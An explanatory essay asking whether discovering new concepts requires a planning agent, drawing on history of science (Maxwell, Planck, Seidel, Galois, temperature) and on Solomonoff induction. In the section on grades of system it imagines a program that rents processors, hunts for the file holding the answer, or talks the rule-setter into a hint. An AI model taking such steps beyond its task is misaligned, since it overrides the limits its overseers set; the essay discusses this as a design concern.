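# Does discovering new concepts require a planning agent?

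## What would it mean for discovery to need a planning agent?

Scientific discovery often means finding a concept that nobody had before and that later work builds on, such as *prime number* or *temperature*. People who find such concepts tend to be curious, to monitor their own thinking and to plan. Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether those traits are necessary. A computer program can compare hypotheses with data and give more weight to those that fit better, with no plan and no aim beyond the calculation. If such a program could arrive at a new concept, planning would be only one way of making discoveries. If it could not, any machine able to make discoveries would have to be an agent of some kind, a system that chooses its steps in order to bring something about. Researchers disagree about the answer, partly because "new", "agent", "planning" and "require" each have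 more than one meaning.

### What makes a concept new

A concept is a reusable unit of thought that sorts cases and supports predictions. Someone who classifies an animal as a *bird* can expect that it may fly off. According to Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, sorting is useful because it lets a thinker apply what they already know. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes one view that concepts are word-like symbols in the mind and another that they are abilities. On the second view, having the concept *cat* means being able to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. This view is more useful for comparing people with machines, because an observer can test for an ability without first settling what goes on inside the person or machine.

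In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. Boden thought psychology should study the first, wider class, since any idea that is new to history is also new to the person who has it. For machines, the stricter standard of newness to history can be useful. Programs have rediscovered scientific laws that people found centuries ago, but a designer who already knows a law may have built part of it into the program.

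Boden also distinguishes three ways an idea can arise. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration finds what the rules of an accepted style of thinking allow. Transformation changes those rules. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the assumption that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms to propose that benzene is a ring. This change opened up aromatic chemistry.

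*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much each constraint in a field matters. It draws the field as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it rests on, and it scores an assumption by the number of rules that depend on it. The highest score always belongs to an axiom, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on everything beneath that rule. One of the paper's examples is Euclid's parallel postulate. If it is changed, the angles of a triangle no longer have to add up to 180 degrees. The score explains why a change had such wide effects, but not how anyone came upon it.

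The line between exploring and transforming is also less firm than it looks. Boden conceded that any rule change, however trivial, makes possible something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge which changes are deep. The AI researcher Alan Bundy argued that transforming can itself be a kind of exploring, in a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). A rugby team explores the game within its rules, and the board that amends those rules transforms the game by exploring a higher-level space of possible rule changes. On this view, a program could transform a field by ordinary search if it had that higher space to search. Bundy added that a human programmer has usually built the higher space, and so has already done the hard part.

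A definition that goes by what the concept does, and not by how it arose, avoids some of this trouble. A genuinely new concept is one that nobody had before and that makes brief or tractable what earlier vocabulary could express only at great length or not at all. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, put nearly the same idea into symbols. Take a language $\mathcal{L}$, a family of tasks $F$ and a search budget $B$. Let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search can find within the budget, and let it be infinite if the search finds none. A new term $\pi$, which turns $\mathcal{L}$ into $\mathcal{L}'$, has to repay the cost of defining it:

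$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

It also has to make some tasks solvable within the budget that weren't before. Read literally, this condition means the inequality holds almost automatically, because a single unsolvable task makes the right-hand side infinite. The inequality adds a real requirement only for tasks that were already solvable.

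*Prime number* passes. It means a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide, so it is built from older ideas, and anyone could write out the long phrase each time. But having a single symbol for it makes searching easier. Suppose a statement about primes takes twelve symbols in a language of twenty symbols, and ten of the twelve spell out "prime". A program that tries every twelve-symbol string faces 20<sup>12</sup>, or about four million billion. With a twenty-first symbol for "prime", the statement shrinks to three symbols, which leaves 9,261 strings to try. Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an old worry that learning can never extend what a thinker can express if it only rearranges concepts the thinker already has. This example suggests that rearranging can still matter a good deal, because it changes what a thinker can find.

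*Blue chair* fails because a single word for it would save just one word per use and would not make any new problem solvable. The failure is a matter of degree, since even a plain combination can pick up knowledge that its parts lack. Shea discusses *pet fish*, which makes people think of something like a goldfish, although *pet* alone suggests a dog or a cat and *fish* alone suggests a salmon or a trout. Combinations also vary in how much they differ from their sources. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examined 627 legal clauses that AI agents proposed and found that most of them recombined human law with technical facts about AI. One clause adapted the idea of duress to an entity whose will can be overwritten by a string of code, which is further from its sources than *blue chair* is but is still a combination.

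The older vocabulary lacked the concept of *temperature*. After a winter night outside, a block of metal feels colder than a block of wood, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, uses this case to argue that temperature was never just a name for how warm things feel. Felt warmth depends on temperature, but also on the material, the texture, the size of the object and the state of the hand. Norsen holds that nobody could have isolated temperature without an instrument. Building the instrument did not require already having the concept, since the makers of the first crude thermometers, in the early 1600s, thought the devices registered felt warmth. On Norsen's account, the concept came from the puzzles that followed when readings and sensations disagreed.

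Separating temperature from heat took longer. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, describes how the chemist Joseph Black mixed equal masses of boiling water and ice at 32°F and got water at 50°F. The hot water had cooled by 162 degrees, but the melted ice had warmed by only 18. The rest of the heat, enough to warm the same mass of water by 144 degrees, had melted the ice without raising its temperature. Nobody can describe this result if they use "heat" and "temperature" to mean the same thing.

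All three verdicts rely on hindsight. Cao and Yang point out that the tasks that would justify a new concept may not exist when someone first thinks of it, so no test available at the time can show its full value. A planner can keep an idea for later use. But Cao and Yang also observe that human science copes partly by having many curious people follow directions with no visible benefit, and such a group can preserve a useful idea even if nobody foresaw its use.

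### Agents and plans

The term "agent" is broader than "planning agent". A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor, can count as an agent, but it cannot plan. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing one's surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has a modest profile. Programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict the shapes of proteins do not usually count as agents, because they only predict and classify.

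Planning here means instrumental planning, which is choosing a step because of its predicted effect on a later goal. A chess player who gives up a knight to win the queen three moves later is planning in this sense, but a thermostat that switches on when a room cools is not. In planning over thoughts, both the steps and the goal lie inside a computation, as when a mathematician tries to prove a lemma, a smaller statement that would help prove a theorem. In planning over the world, the planner chooses steps, such as ordering a chemical or persuading a colleague, for their effects outside the computation.

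Two other traits of human discoverers overlap with planning. Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, such as by dropping an approach that isn't working, and much of it is planning what to think about next. Curiosity is a drive to gain information or to learn, or a reward for doing so. It need not involve planning, since a creature that only turns towards whatever surprises it is slightly curious.

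### Five grades of system

One small task can distinguish five grades of system, from no planning to planning over the world. Someone reads out, in order, the whole numbers that fit a hidden rule, starting with 3, 5, 7. The solver has to state the rule, which is "odd prime".

In **passive elimination**, the program starts with a finished list of all the rules it can represent and consider, called its hypothesis space. It eliminates or downgrades rules that fit badly with numbers it did not choose. After 3, 5, 7, the rule "even numbers" is gone and "odd numbers from 3 up" fits well until the next number is 11 instead of 9. The rule "odd prime" survives if it was on the list. Otherwise, the program ends with no rule or one that fits poorly, and more numbers will not help.

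**Fixed search over candidates.** Here the program generates candidate rules instead of taking them from a list. It combines building blocks, such as multiplication and "there is no number such that", in every possible way, shortest first, and tests each result against the numbers so far. Eventually it will produce "odd, above 1, and with no divisor between 1 and itself", a rule that nobody typed in. The designer set the order of the search beforehand, so the program never tries one rule because it might lead to a better one.

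**A fixed rule for choosing experiments.** The program can now propose numbers and learn whether they belong to the concept. It always uses the same formula, which picks the number that splits the remaining rules most evenly. If "odd numbers" and "odd primes" both remain after 3, 5 and 7, it proposes 9 rather than 11, because both rules include 11 but only the first includes 9. Choosing observations this way is active inquiry, and it can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If every answer eliminates half the remaining rules, ten questions cut a thousand rules down to one, whereas questions that each eliminate a single rule could take 999. By the definition above, this is a borderline case of planning, because the formula scores each question by its predicted effect on the program's uncertainty. It gets its own grade because it looks only one question ahead and forms no intermediate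 aims.

**Learned planning over thoughts.** Training on earlier puzzles has taught this program to predict which lines of thought will help. It takes the gaps between neighbouring numbers and gets 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, which looks promising until it reaches the gap of 6 between 23 and 29. It drops that line and tries to find what the missing odd numbers 9, 15, 21, 25 and 27 have in common. Each is a product of smaller odd numbers, and the rule for the sequence is that its numbers are not. The program works on the missing numbers only because the answer would help it find that rule.

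**Planning over the world.** The rule-setter and the computer are both part of the world, so a program of this grade might rent more processors, look for the file that contains the rule, or talk the rule-setter into giving a hint. Some of this is ordinary research conduct, like a chemist applying for a grant to buy a spectrometer. Proposing the number 9 also reaches outside the computation in a thin sense, but the formula used to choose that number covers only the answer.

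These grades rank systems by how much they plan, not by how much they can discover. A fixed search on an enormous computer may discover more than a weak planner. Cao and Yang instead rank systems by how far the systems create their own concepts and set their own standards of success. DreamCoder, a program that builds a library of reusable code as it solves problems, reaches the third of their four levels, although it plans no actions in the world. The dispute is over whether a system can reach the top level while doing little planning.

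### Three readings of "require"

Someone who says that discovery requires planning may mean that no system without planning could, even in principle, reach a genuinely new concept, however long it ran. A single counterexample would refute this, even an extremely slow one.

A weaker claim is that discovery requires planning when time, data and computing power are limited to what somebody could actually have. A machine that tests a billion strings a second would take about seven weeks to test every twelve-symbol string in the earlier example, and some 500 trillion years to test every string of twenty-four symbols. A fixed search might therefore be able to find a concept in principle but never find it in practice. The open question is whether planning is the only way to shorten the search. A better vocabulary also shortens it, as the symbol for "prime" did.

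On the remaining reading, developers who reward systems for discoveries tend to get planners, because planning helps and training strengthens whatever helps. This could be true even if a system could make discoveries without planning, using a reasonable amount of resources. We can only settle whether it is true by studying the behaviour and inner workings of trained systems.

The stronger readings imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If planning is necessary in principle, it is also necessary with feasible resources, and then any training that succeeds with those resources must produce it. Much of the case for agency supports only the weaker readings. Chai and Railton, for example, argue that acting is a way of learning, since the result of an action can contradict what the agent expected. They point to AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing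 against itself. This is good evidence that acting and planning help a learner, but it does not show that nothing else would have worked. AlphaZero also made its moves inside a game on a computer, so it is an example of planning over thoughts.

The answer matters for the design of AI systems that do research. If discovery needs planning over the world, a research AI without goals could not come up with new ideas. This would apply to Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which is supposed to explain observations without pursuing goals. Chai and Railton argue that AI agents are both useful and dangerous because they find their own means to an end. This spares people from specifying every step, but it also lets agents take steps that nobody has checked. If planning over thoughts is enough for discovery, a developer could in principle let an AI plan its thoughts without letting it plan over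 the world. Some AI safety researchers doubt that this separation would hold, because they think hard thinking already depends on the skills that make a system good at achieving its goals in the world.

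## How have people come by new concepts?

Until recently, almost every scientific concept came from people, so most of the evidence about how new concepts arise is in the history of science. Historians have studied a few inventors closely enough to say what each one wanted, what they saw or built, and whether they were looking for the concept. The inventors in the five cases below had plans, but they seldom planned to find the concept.

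### The electromagnetic field

In the 1850s physicists disagreed about how an electric current in one wire affects a current in another. Some thought the wires act on each other directly across the gap, and looked for a formula for the attraction. Others thought something happens in the space between the wires, which is the core idea of the field concept. In *Does Narrative Matter*, Wise quotes James Clerk Maxwell's 1855 advice to keep both pictures in use.

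Michael Faraday worked towards the concept of a field for over twenty years. According to Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, his contribution began in 1832 at the latest, with magnetic "lines of force", the curves along which iron filings settle around a magnet. He speculated that cutting across these lines might produce a current. He also left a sealed note at the Royal Society to claim priority for the idea that magnetic influence takes time to travel. But he did not write the word "field" in his diary until 1845, or publish it until 1851. Historians have argued about when Faraday "had" the concept. Nersessian thinks they wrongly assumed that a concept has one fixed definition, when this one went through a series of related versions. It took shape as Faraday tried to explain how magnets and currents affect each other.

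Maxwell wanted a mathematical theory of Faraday's lines of force, and in 1861 and 1862 he worked one out by imagining a machine. He began with a space full of tiny vortices whose axes lay along the lines. Neighbouring vortices turn in the same direction, so their surfaces move in opposite directions where they meet and would grind against each other. Engineers avoid this in gear trains by putting an idle wheel between two cogs, and Maxwell likewise put small particles between the vortices. Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Boltzmann, and Hertz on Models and Analogies in Physics*, quotes the passage in which Maxwell used the movement of these particles to represent an electric current.

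Part of the machine also had to be elastic. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* (Nappo, 2021) describes how Maxwell used this elasticity to add a term, the "displacement current", to Ampère's law, which relates magnetism to electric current. With the extra term, a changing electric field produces magnetism even where no current flows. Maxwell used the completed equations to show that light is an electromagnetic wave. The vortices do not exist, and Physics World points out that Maxwell called the model "imaginary".

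Most psychological experiments on analogy give people a ready-made comparison. In one, they read about an army that splits up to capture a fortress surrounded by mines, then try to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue. The answer is to spread the rays out. Nersessian argues that Maxwell had no ready-made comparison for electricity and had to build one. Each version of his model combined demands from mechanics and electromagnetism, so it could have properties that neither subject had supplied alone. Maxwell worked out what followed, kept what fitted and changed the rest. Eventually he could derive the equations from general statements about energy, without the vortices in his model. Davies (1999), summarising Nersessian's earlier work, notes that the final laws no longer translate back into the mechanics Maxwell had used to build them. The electromagnetic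 field is therefore a good example of a new concept made from old parts.

Maxwell's case is also good evidence that goals help. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy holds that people carry over whichever connected system of relations matches best. Gentner and colleagues point out that someone can understand an analogy without having a goal. Nersessian replies that somebody still has to select which relations to compare, and that in the cases she has studied, the problem solver's goal guides that selection at every stage. But the goals could be quite local. The particles in Maxwell's model solved a mechanical difficulty, and they also turned out to give him a picture of electric current.

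### Planck's energy elements

Max Planck put the quantum into a calculation years before physicists agreed on what it meant. In 1895 he had set out to explain why physical processes run in one direction, for example why hot coffee cools but never reheats itself. The second law of thermodynamics states that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never decreases in an isolated system. Ludwig Boltzmann had explained the law statistically, and his explanation allowed for a decrease but made it extremely unlikely. Planck wanted a law without exceptions and hoped to derive it from electromagnetic theory.

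Potters's *Opening up HPS-debates* traces how Planck arrived at his radiation formula. Planck studied the radiation inside a heated cavity, whose mix of frequencies depends only on the temperature. He modelled the walls as a set of resonators, tiny electrical oscillators that absorb and emit radiation. By 1899 he had derived a formula that Wilhelm Wien had already proposed and that experiments seemed to support. Then measurements in the infrared began to disagree with it. In the autumn of 1900 Planck interpolated between Wien's formula, which worked at high frequencies, and the new measurements at low ones. The resulting formula fitted all the data, but he had no theory to explain it.

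To get one, he borrowed a method of counting from Boltzmann. Suppose that $N$ resonators share a total energy cut into $P$ equal elements of size $\varepsilon$. The number of ways to share them out is

$$W = \frac{(N+P-1)!}{(N-1)!\,P!}$$

Two resonators, for example, can share three elements in four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. Planck set the entropy equal to $k \ln W$, where $k$ is a constant. Ordinary thermodynamics then gives the average energy of a resonator at temperature $T$:

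$$U = \frac{\varepsilon}{e^{\varepsilon/kT}-1}$$

Boltzmann had let his elements shrink to zero at the end of the calculation. If Planck had done the same, $U$ would have become $kT$ at every frequency, which is badly wrong at high frequencies. Instead, he set $\varepsilon$ equal to $h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the resonator's frequency and $h$ is a new constant of nature, and obtained his formula.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck did not believe until after 1906 that a resonator can hold only a whole number of energy elements, though textbooks usually credit Planck with that idea. Planck's derivation relied on Maxwell's equations, under which energy varies continuously. In an essay for Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues' *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (2000), Olivier Darrigol adds a detail that historians almost never quote. Planck wrote that if the total energy did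 not divide into a whole number of elements, one could take a nearby whole number, which would have been unnecessary if he had thought that energy came only in whole elements.

Kuhn's critics also have a point. Martin Klein held that the quanta were in the theory whatever Planck believed, and Darrigol observes that copying Boltzmann's method faithfully would have led to the wrong formula. Darrigol, like Allan Needell, thinks Planck left open what went on inside a resonator. But even Klein thought Planck had not fully grasped how radical the step was. In his 1920 Nobel lecture, Planck credited Einstein with the first breakthrough in putting the quantum to use.

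Planck's original plan failed, and by about 1914 he had accepted Boltzmann's statistical view of entropy, which he had spent years trying to avoid. The constant he introduced along the way became the basis of quantum theory, largely because other physicists gave it a meaning he had not.

### Uniform convergence

Augustin-Louis Cauchy's textbook of 1821 contains a theorem about adding up infinitely many functions. Suppose that each function is continuous, which roughly means that its graph has no jumps, and that the sum settles on a definite value at every point. Cauchy concluded that the sum must be continuous too. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. Abel's example was

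$$\sin x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x - \dots$$

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum climbs in a straight line and then drops abruptly at $x = \pi$.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this as a general pattern in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). Someone makes a conjecture and gives a rough proof, and then counterexamples turn up. Someone else finds the hidden assumption in the proof that the counterexamples violate, and adds it to the theorem as a condition. Lakatos called the new condition a "proof-generated concept".

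The hidden assumption in this case is easy to miss. Split the sum $s(x)$ into its first $n$ terms, $s_n(x)$, and the remainder, $r_n(x)$. The change in the sum between $x$ and a nearby point $x+a$ is

$$s(x+a)-s(x) = [s_n(x+a)-s_n(x)] + r_n(x+a) - r_n(x)$$

The part in brackets is small when $a$ is small, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remainders are small if $n$ is large enough. Under ordinary convergence, how large $n$ must be can vary from point to point, but the proof needs a single $n$ that works for $x$ and all the points near it. Uniform convergence means that one $n$ works everywhere in the range.

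Cauchy illustrated this when he returned to the theorem in 1853. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017) reproduces his calculation for a series like Abel's but with plus signs throughout, whose sum jumps at 0. The remainder tends to 0 at any fixed $x$ as terms are added, but at $x = 1/n$ the remainder after $n$ terms stays near 0.62 however large $n$ becomes.

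Abel had dealt with the exceptions by recommending that mathematicians state such theorems only for functions they could expand as power series, where the exceptions do not arise. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains that Lakatos thought this too drastic because it leaves out many functions for which the theorem holds. Philipp Ludwig von Seidel did better in 1847 by examining Cauchy's proof and finding the missing condition. Of the five concepts, this condition comes closest to being something a person searched for. On Lakatos's account, Seidel could describe it before he found it, as a condition that Cauchy's proof relies on and Abel's series does not meet.

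The real history was messier, as Lakatos acknowledged when he joked that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions." Karl Weierstrass, whom many regard as the inventor of the modern concept of uniform convergence, seems to have taken a different route. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, found no sign that Weierstrass ever referred to Seidel's work or to Cauchy's theorem by name. The earliest firm evidence is an 1861 lecture in which Weierstrass asked when an infinite sum can be differentiated term by term. He first needed the sum to be continuous, so he met Cauchy's problem while working on his own.

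Cauchy may not have made a mistake. Bascelli and colleagues argue that he worked with infinitesimals, numbers closer to zero than any ordinary fraction, and that in 1853 he required the remainder to be negligible at infinitesimal values of $x$ too. That condition is equivalent to uniform convergence. According to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, Lakatos also argued that the confusion came from different ideas of the number line. If they are right, later mathematicians made explicit a condition that Cauchy was already using.

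### Groups

Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots, such as square roots and cube roots. By 1831, according to MacTutor's *The development of group theory*, he had understood that the answer depends on certain rearrangements of an equation's solutions. These rearrangements form a group, which means that doing any two of them in succession gives another rearrangement in the collection.

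For three letters in a row, the moves "leave them alone", "move the last letter to the front" and "move the last two letters to the front" form a group, because doing any two of them in succession has the same result as doing one of the three. The moves "leave them alone", "swap the first two" and "swap the last two" do not form a group, because one swap followed by the other moves all three letters, which none of these moves does.

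Galois relied on this property throughout his work but wrote it down only on 29 May 1832, the night before his fatal duel. According to *What Groups Were* (Neumann, 1999), Siméon Denis Poisson, who had refereed Galois' paper a year earlier, had to work out for himself what Galois meant by "groupe". Galois also used the word in two ways, for a set of arrangements and for the moves between them. *The Significance of Proposition II in Galois' Mémoire* (2026) reconstructs the rule that connects these uses: a set of arrangements qualifies if the same moves lead to the others from whichever arrangement one starts with. Groups were a tool for Galois, and *Schröder e la Teoria dei Gruppi* (2013) suggests that any other concept that did the job would have suited him just as well.

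In 1854 Arthur Cayley tried to define a group by how its members combine, whatever they are. Viewed this way, the three moves above have the same structure as adding hours on a three-hour clock. MacTutor's *The abstract group concept*, based on a lecture by Peter Neumann, calls Cayley's definition "really a mess". Cayley treated the members as operations, but he also required that bracketing a series of them differently not change the result, which is automatically true of operations.

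*Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026) credits Cayley with essentially proving, also in 1854, that every abstract group has the same structure as some group of rearrangements. So the abstract definition brought in no new structures. The definition's value became clear only towards the end of the century, after mathematicians had found the same structure in geometry, number theory and analysis. MacTutor notes that it was a sideline until then. Unlike Galois, whose groups came out of work on equations, Cayley deliberately sought the general concept, but he did so decades before most mathematicians had much use for it.

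### Temperature

The first thermometer makers were thinking of warmth as people feel it, so they cannot have been looking for temperature in the modern sense. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang (2004) asks how anyone at the time could have found out whether a thermometer was right. A simple mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding evenly as it gets hotter. To check this, an experimenter has to compare the mercury's expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust.

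On Chang's account, people got out of this circle gradually. Their senses were good enough to show that the liquid in a tube usually rose when things felt hotter. The tube proved steadier than the senses, so people began to trust it over their hands when the two disagreed. Instrument makers used fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to add a scale. Experimenters then found that even boiling water varied in temperature, so they had to agree on standard conditions.

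In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers while assuming as little as possible about the nature of heat. He required only that instruments of the same kind agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

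Each of these people could aim for a better instrument by the standards of the day without foreseeing the concept that would result. But they had to act in the world, by blowing glass and boiling water, and Faraday also relied on experiments. Maxwell, Seidel and Galois reached their concepts mostly on paper. Planck used measurements he had not chosen, which other people in Berlin had made partly to improve measurement standards.

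### Multiple discovery

Cauchy published his own definition of a group in 1845, a year before Galois's papers appeared in print. He called it a "system of conjugate substitutions" and wrote 25 papers about it in about five months. Neumann thinks it almost certain that Cauchy reached the idea independently, although Cauchy had some of Galois's work in his hands in 1829, but the notes of Neumann's later lecture suggest at least some unconscious influence from Galois. Leopold Kronecker described much the same structure in 1870 while working on number theory, without mentioning groups. Ernst Schröder also reached it without knowing Galois's work, called it an "algorithm" and gave it only a few pages. Uniform convergence also had several inventors, including George Stokes and Seidel, who published on it in the same year.

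Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, reported on 264 such discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Kuhn (1959), in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*, counted twelve people who grasped the essentials of energy conservation within a few decades. He attributed the coincidence to what they shared. Physicists had recently found many ways to turn one kind of force into another, as a battery turns chemical action into electric current. Many of the twelve also worked on engines, and several had absorbed a German philosophy that treated nature as a unity.

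The materials available at the time therefore seem to matter more than any one person's plan. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce similarly argued in the nineteenth century that once scientists had agreed on certain constraints, they came to the same conclusion without communicating (mentioned in Aguilar and Aguirre, 2025, *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed*). Mathematicians would probably have arrived at the concept of a group without Galois.

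Independent discoverers do not always find the same thing, however. Kuhn thought that his twelve had found different pieces of what later became one theory, and Kronecker's definition covered only finite systems in which the order of combination makes no difference. Multiples are also weak evidence about how discoverers work. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two men would grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. But people who plan carefully without knowing of each other's work would also sometimes make the same discovery, so Merton's counts cannot be used to tell planners from anyone else.

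Multiple discovery shows at most that no particular plan was necessary. Without Galois, there would still have been Cauchy, who also had goals and chose steps to reach them.

### No discoverers without plans

Every inventor in these cases and everyone in Merton's sample was a planning agent, but that doesn't show that discovery requires planning. To test that, a historian would have to compare these people with discoverers who could not plan, and human history does not contain any.

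We can still learn from history which steps planning helped with. Maxwell used his problem to decide which features of the vortices to keep. Planck knew which formula he had to derive and adjusted Boltzmann's method until he got it. Seidel searched the proof for a gap because he knew there had to be one. Each of them could state his immediate goal in existing vocabulary. Planning a route to the new concept itself is much harder, because a plan requires some description of its goal. Seidel had such a description, but Planck did not have one for quantum theory.

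Published papers can make research look more deliberate than it was, so it helps to observe researchers as they work. Nersessian's research group collected data in each of two bioengineering laboratories for two years and then followed up for two more. One laboratory grew networks of rat neurons in a dish with 64 electrodes and tried to get them to learn, meaning to respond consistently to a stimulus. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish. The laboratory's researchers classed these bursts as noise, a term from engineering, and took over a year to work out how to quiet them, but the quieted network still did not learn.

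One member of the laboratory then built a computer simulation of such a dish, with an animated display of its activity. In the display, the group noticed that the bursts followed a few recurring patterns. This led them to new concepts under which a burst could be a signal as well as noise, so they could use bursts to teach the network. They had planned the experiments and the simulation, but part of their plan had been to get rid of the bursts that the new concepts explained.

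These cases can't settle whether discovery needs planning in principle. They do support the weaker claim that planning reduces the effort of discovery, because Maxwell, Planck and Seidel each had far more possible steps available than they could have tried. They leave open how much effort planning saves and whether something else could have saved as much. Variation without foresight might find such ideas too, and a learner that only rules out hypotheses might fail to reach any that nobody had put on its list. A program that tried every combination of vortices, particles and springs might also have arrived at the displacement current, but nobody can work out from Maxwell's papers how long that would have taken.

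## Can ruling out hypotheses produce an idea that was not among them?

Passively ruling out hypotheses is the simplest alternative to planning, but it can only select from the hypotheses it starts with, so what it can discover depends on where they come from. A person might write a short list, but mathematicians have also described learners whose hypotheses include every pattern a computer could calculate. The possibility that these learners discover new concepts is harder to dismiss.

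### Elimination from a short list

Suppose someone draws numbers at random, with replacement, from those between 1 and 30 that fit a hidden rule. A program starts with three candidate rules and assigns each a probability of one third. "Odd numbers" covers 15 numbers, "odd primes" covers 9 and "multiples of 3" covers 10. If the true rule covers 9 numbers, each has a 1 in 9 chance of being drawn, so a number that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one is stronger evidence for the narrow one.

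After each draw, the program applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis $h$ by the probability that $h$ gave to the observed number $d$, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(h)\,P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(d \mid h')}$$

The first number is 3, which fits all three rules, so their weights are now in the ratio 1/15 to 1/9 to 1/10. The next number, 7, eliminates "multiples of 3".

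| Number drawn | Odd numbers | Odd primes | Multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 7 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| 19 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

After four draws, the program has put all its weight on the rule "odd numbers". But the hidden rule was "one less than a multiple of 4", which covers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27. All of these are odd, so no later draw will count against "odd numbers". The true rule can't gain weight either, because it started at zero and each update only multiplies the weight a rule already has.

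### A list of every program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose list leaves out nothing that a computer could calculate. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a general-purpose computer can run, written as strings of 0s and 1s. A program of length $\ell$ bits gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from going above 1. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the resulting probability of a string $x$ as a sum over every program whose output begins with $x$:

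$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the probability of $x$ followed by 0 with that of $x$ followed by 1. After 01010101, for example, one surviving program repeats "01" forever, and another prints these eight bits and then only 1s. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, so the learner expects a 0.

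Solomonoff also showed how little such a learner gets wrong. Suppose that the data come from a source $\mu$, which may involve chance as long as a program can compute the chances. Let $K(\mu)$, the complexity of the source, be the length in bits of the shortest such program. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the bound on the total expected squared error over an endless sequence of predictions:

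$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1 \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) - \mu(1 \mid x_1 \ldots x_t)\bigr)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The bound holds because the true source is itself on the list, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The learner therefore assigns any data at least that fraction of the probability that the true source assigns. In natural logarithms, this means the learner's total log loss exceeds the true source's by at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For each bit, the expected excess loss is at least twice the squared error, which accounts for the 2 in the bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it counts the error on both possible next symbols.

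If the shortest program for the source is 100 bits long, the total comes to about 35. A forecast that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 140, however long the learner runs.

The guarantee weakens when only part of the data follows a pattern. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit copies the one before it, but the other bits could be anything. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that errors on the predictable bits still shrink to zero, but the bound on their total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. Scientists often face data like this, since they can explain only the part they study. Ordinary random noise, such as coin tosses, doesn't weaken the guarantee in this way, because a short program can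 compute its probabilities.

Solomonoff's learner is the best evidence against the claim that discovery requires planning in principle. It does not choose its data or form intermediate aims, yet its predictions would come to follow the rule "one less than a multiple of 4", or a law of physics that nobody has thought of, if a computer could calculate the consequences. Some of the programs on its list would be planners, but the learner does not need them to find a rule like the one about multiples of 4.

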